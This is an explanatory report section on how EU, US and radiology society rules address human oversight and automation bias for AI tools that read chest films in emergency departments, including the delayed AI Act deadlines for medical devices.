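*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also enable those people to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. A company supplying a chest film tool would find this hard to do without making clear which findings the tool looks for and which it often misses.

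Hospitals have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and notify the supplier and the authorities. In an emergency department at night, the doctor who acts on the AI result may be the only person able to oversee it, so training only the radiologists would probably not be enough.

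Hospitals must keep the automatic AI logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate most missed pneumothoraces, but a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may have no record of what the AI showed when a missed cancer comes to light a year later.

None of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, which also lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The 2030 date could affect some publicly run hospitals. The technical standards that would help suppliers show compliance are also late. Only one, on quality management,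 has appeared, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The duties may never apply in this form to chest film tools. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that a December 2025 European Commission proposal would remove AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific requirements later. The European Parliament's health committee has since backed a largely unchanged version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

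Even if Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may not change much, given Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts about training and instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not properly address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a supplier could warn about over-reliance in the manual while the hospital sets its screens to show "No Finding Detected" before the film.

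#### The United States

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore regulates tools that read chest films as medical devices. Aydin and colleagues cite a review of 882 AI products that the FDA had assessed, 154 of which had uses in emergency medicine, mostly in radiology.

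In the 2022 version of its guidance on decision-support software, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single specific answer and when the user has little time. Both conditions apply to a "normal" label in an emergency department. But the guidance mainly helps developers work out whether their software counts as a medical device, and does not tell hospitals how to check for abnormalities that both the AI and the clinician missed.

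US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, but this requirement is of little use for an AI false negative that nobody has recognised.

#### Radiology societies

Radiology societies from the US, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued legally non-binding joint advice in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They recommend testing a tool on the hospital's own kind of patients before introducing it, then monitoring it for changes in accuracy. They want radiologists and other users to learn its limits. They warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the AI properly. Emergency doctors are also most likely to be reading films alone in these conditions.

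Brady and colleagues add that the developer and the hospital, as well as the clinician, may be legally responsible for poor care involving AI. A hospital that gives emergency doctors an AI result therefore has its own reasons to record how they use it and to re-read some of the films the AI marked as clear.
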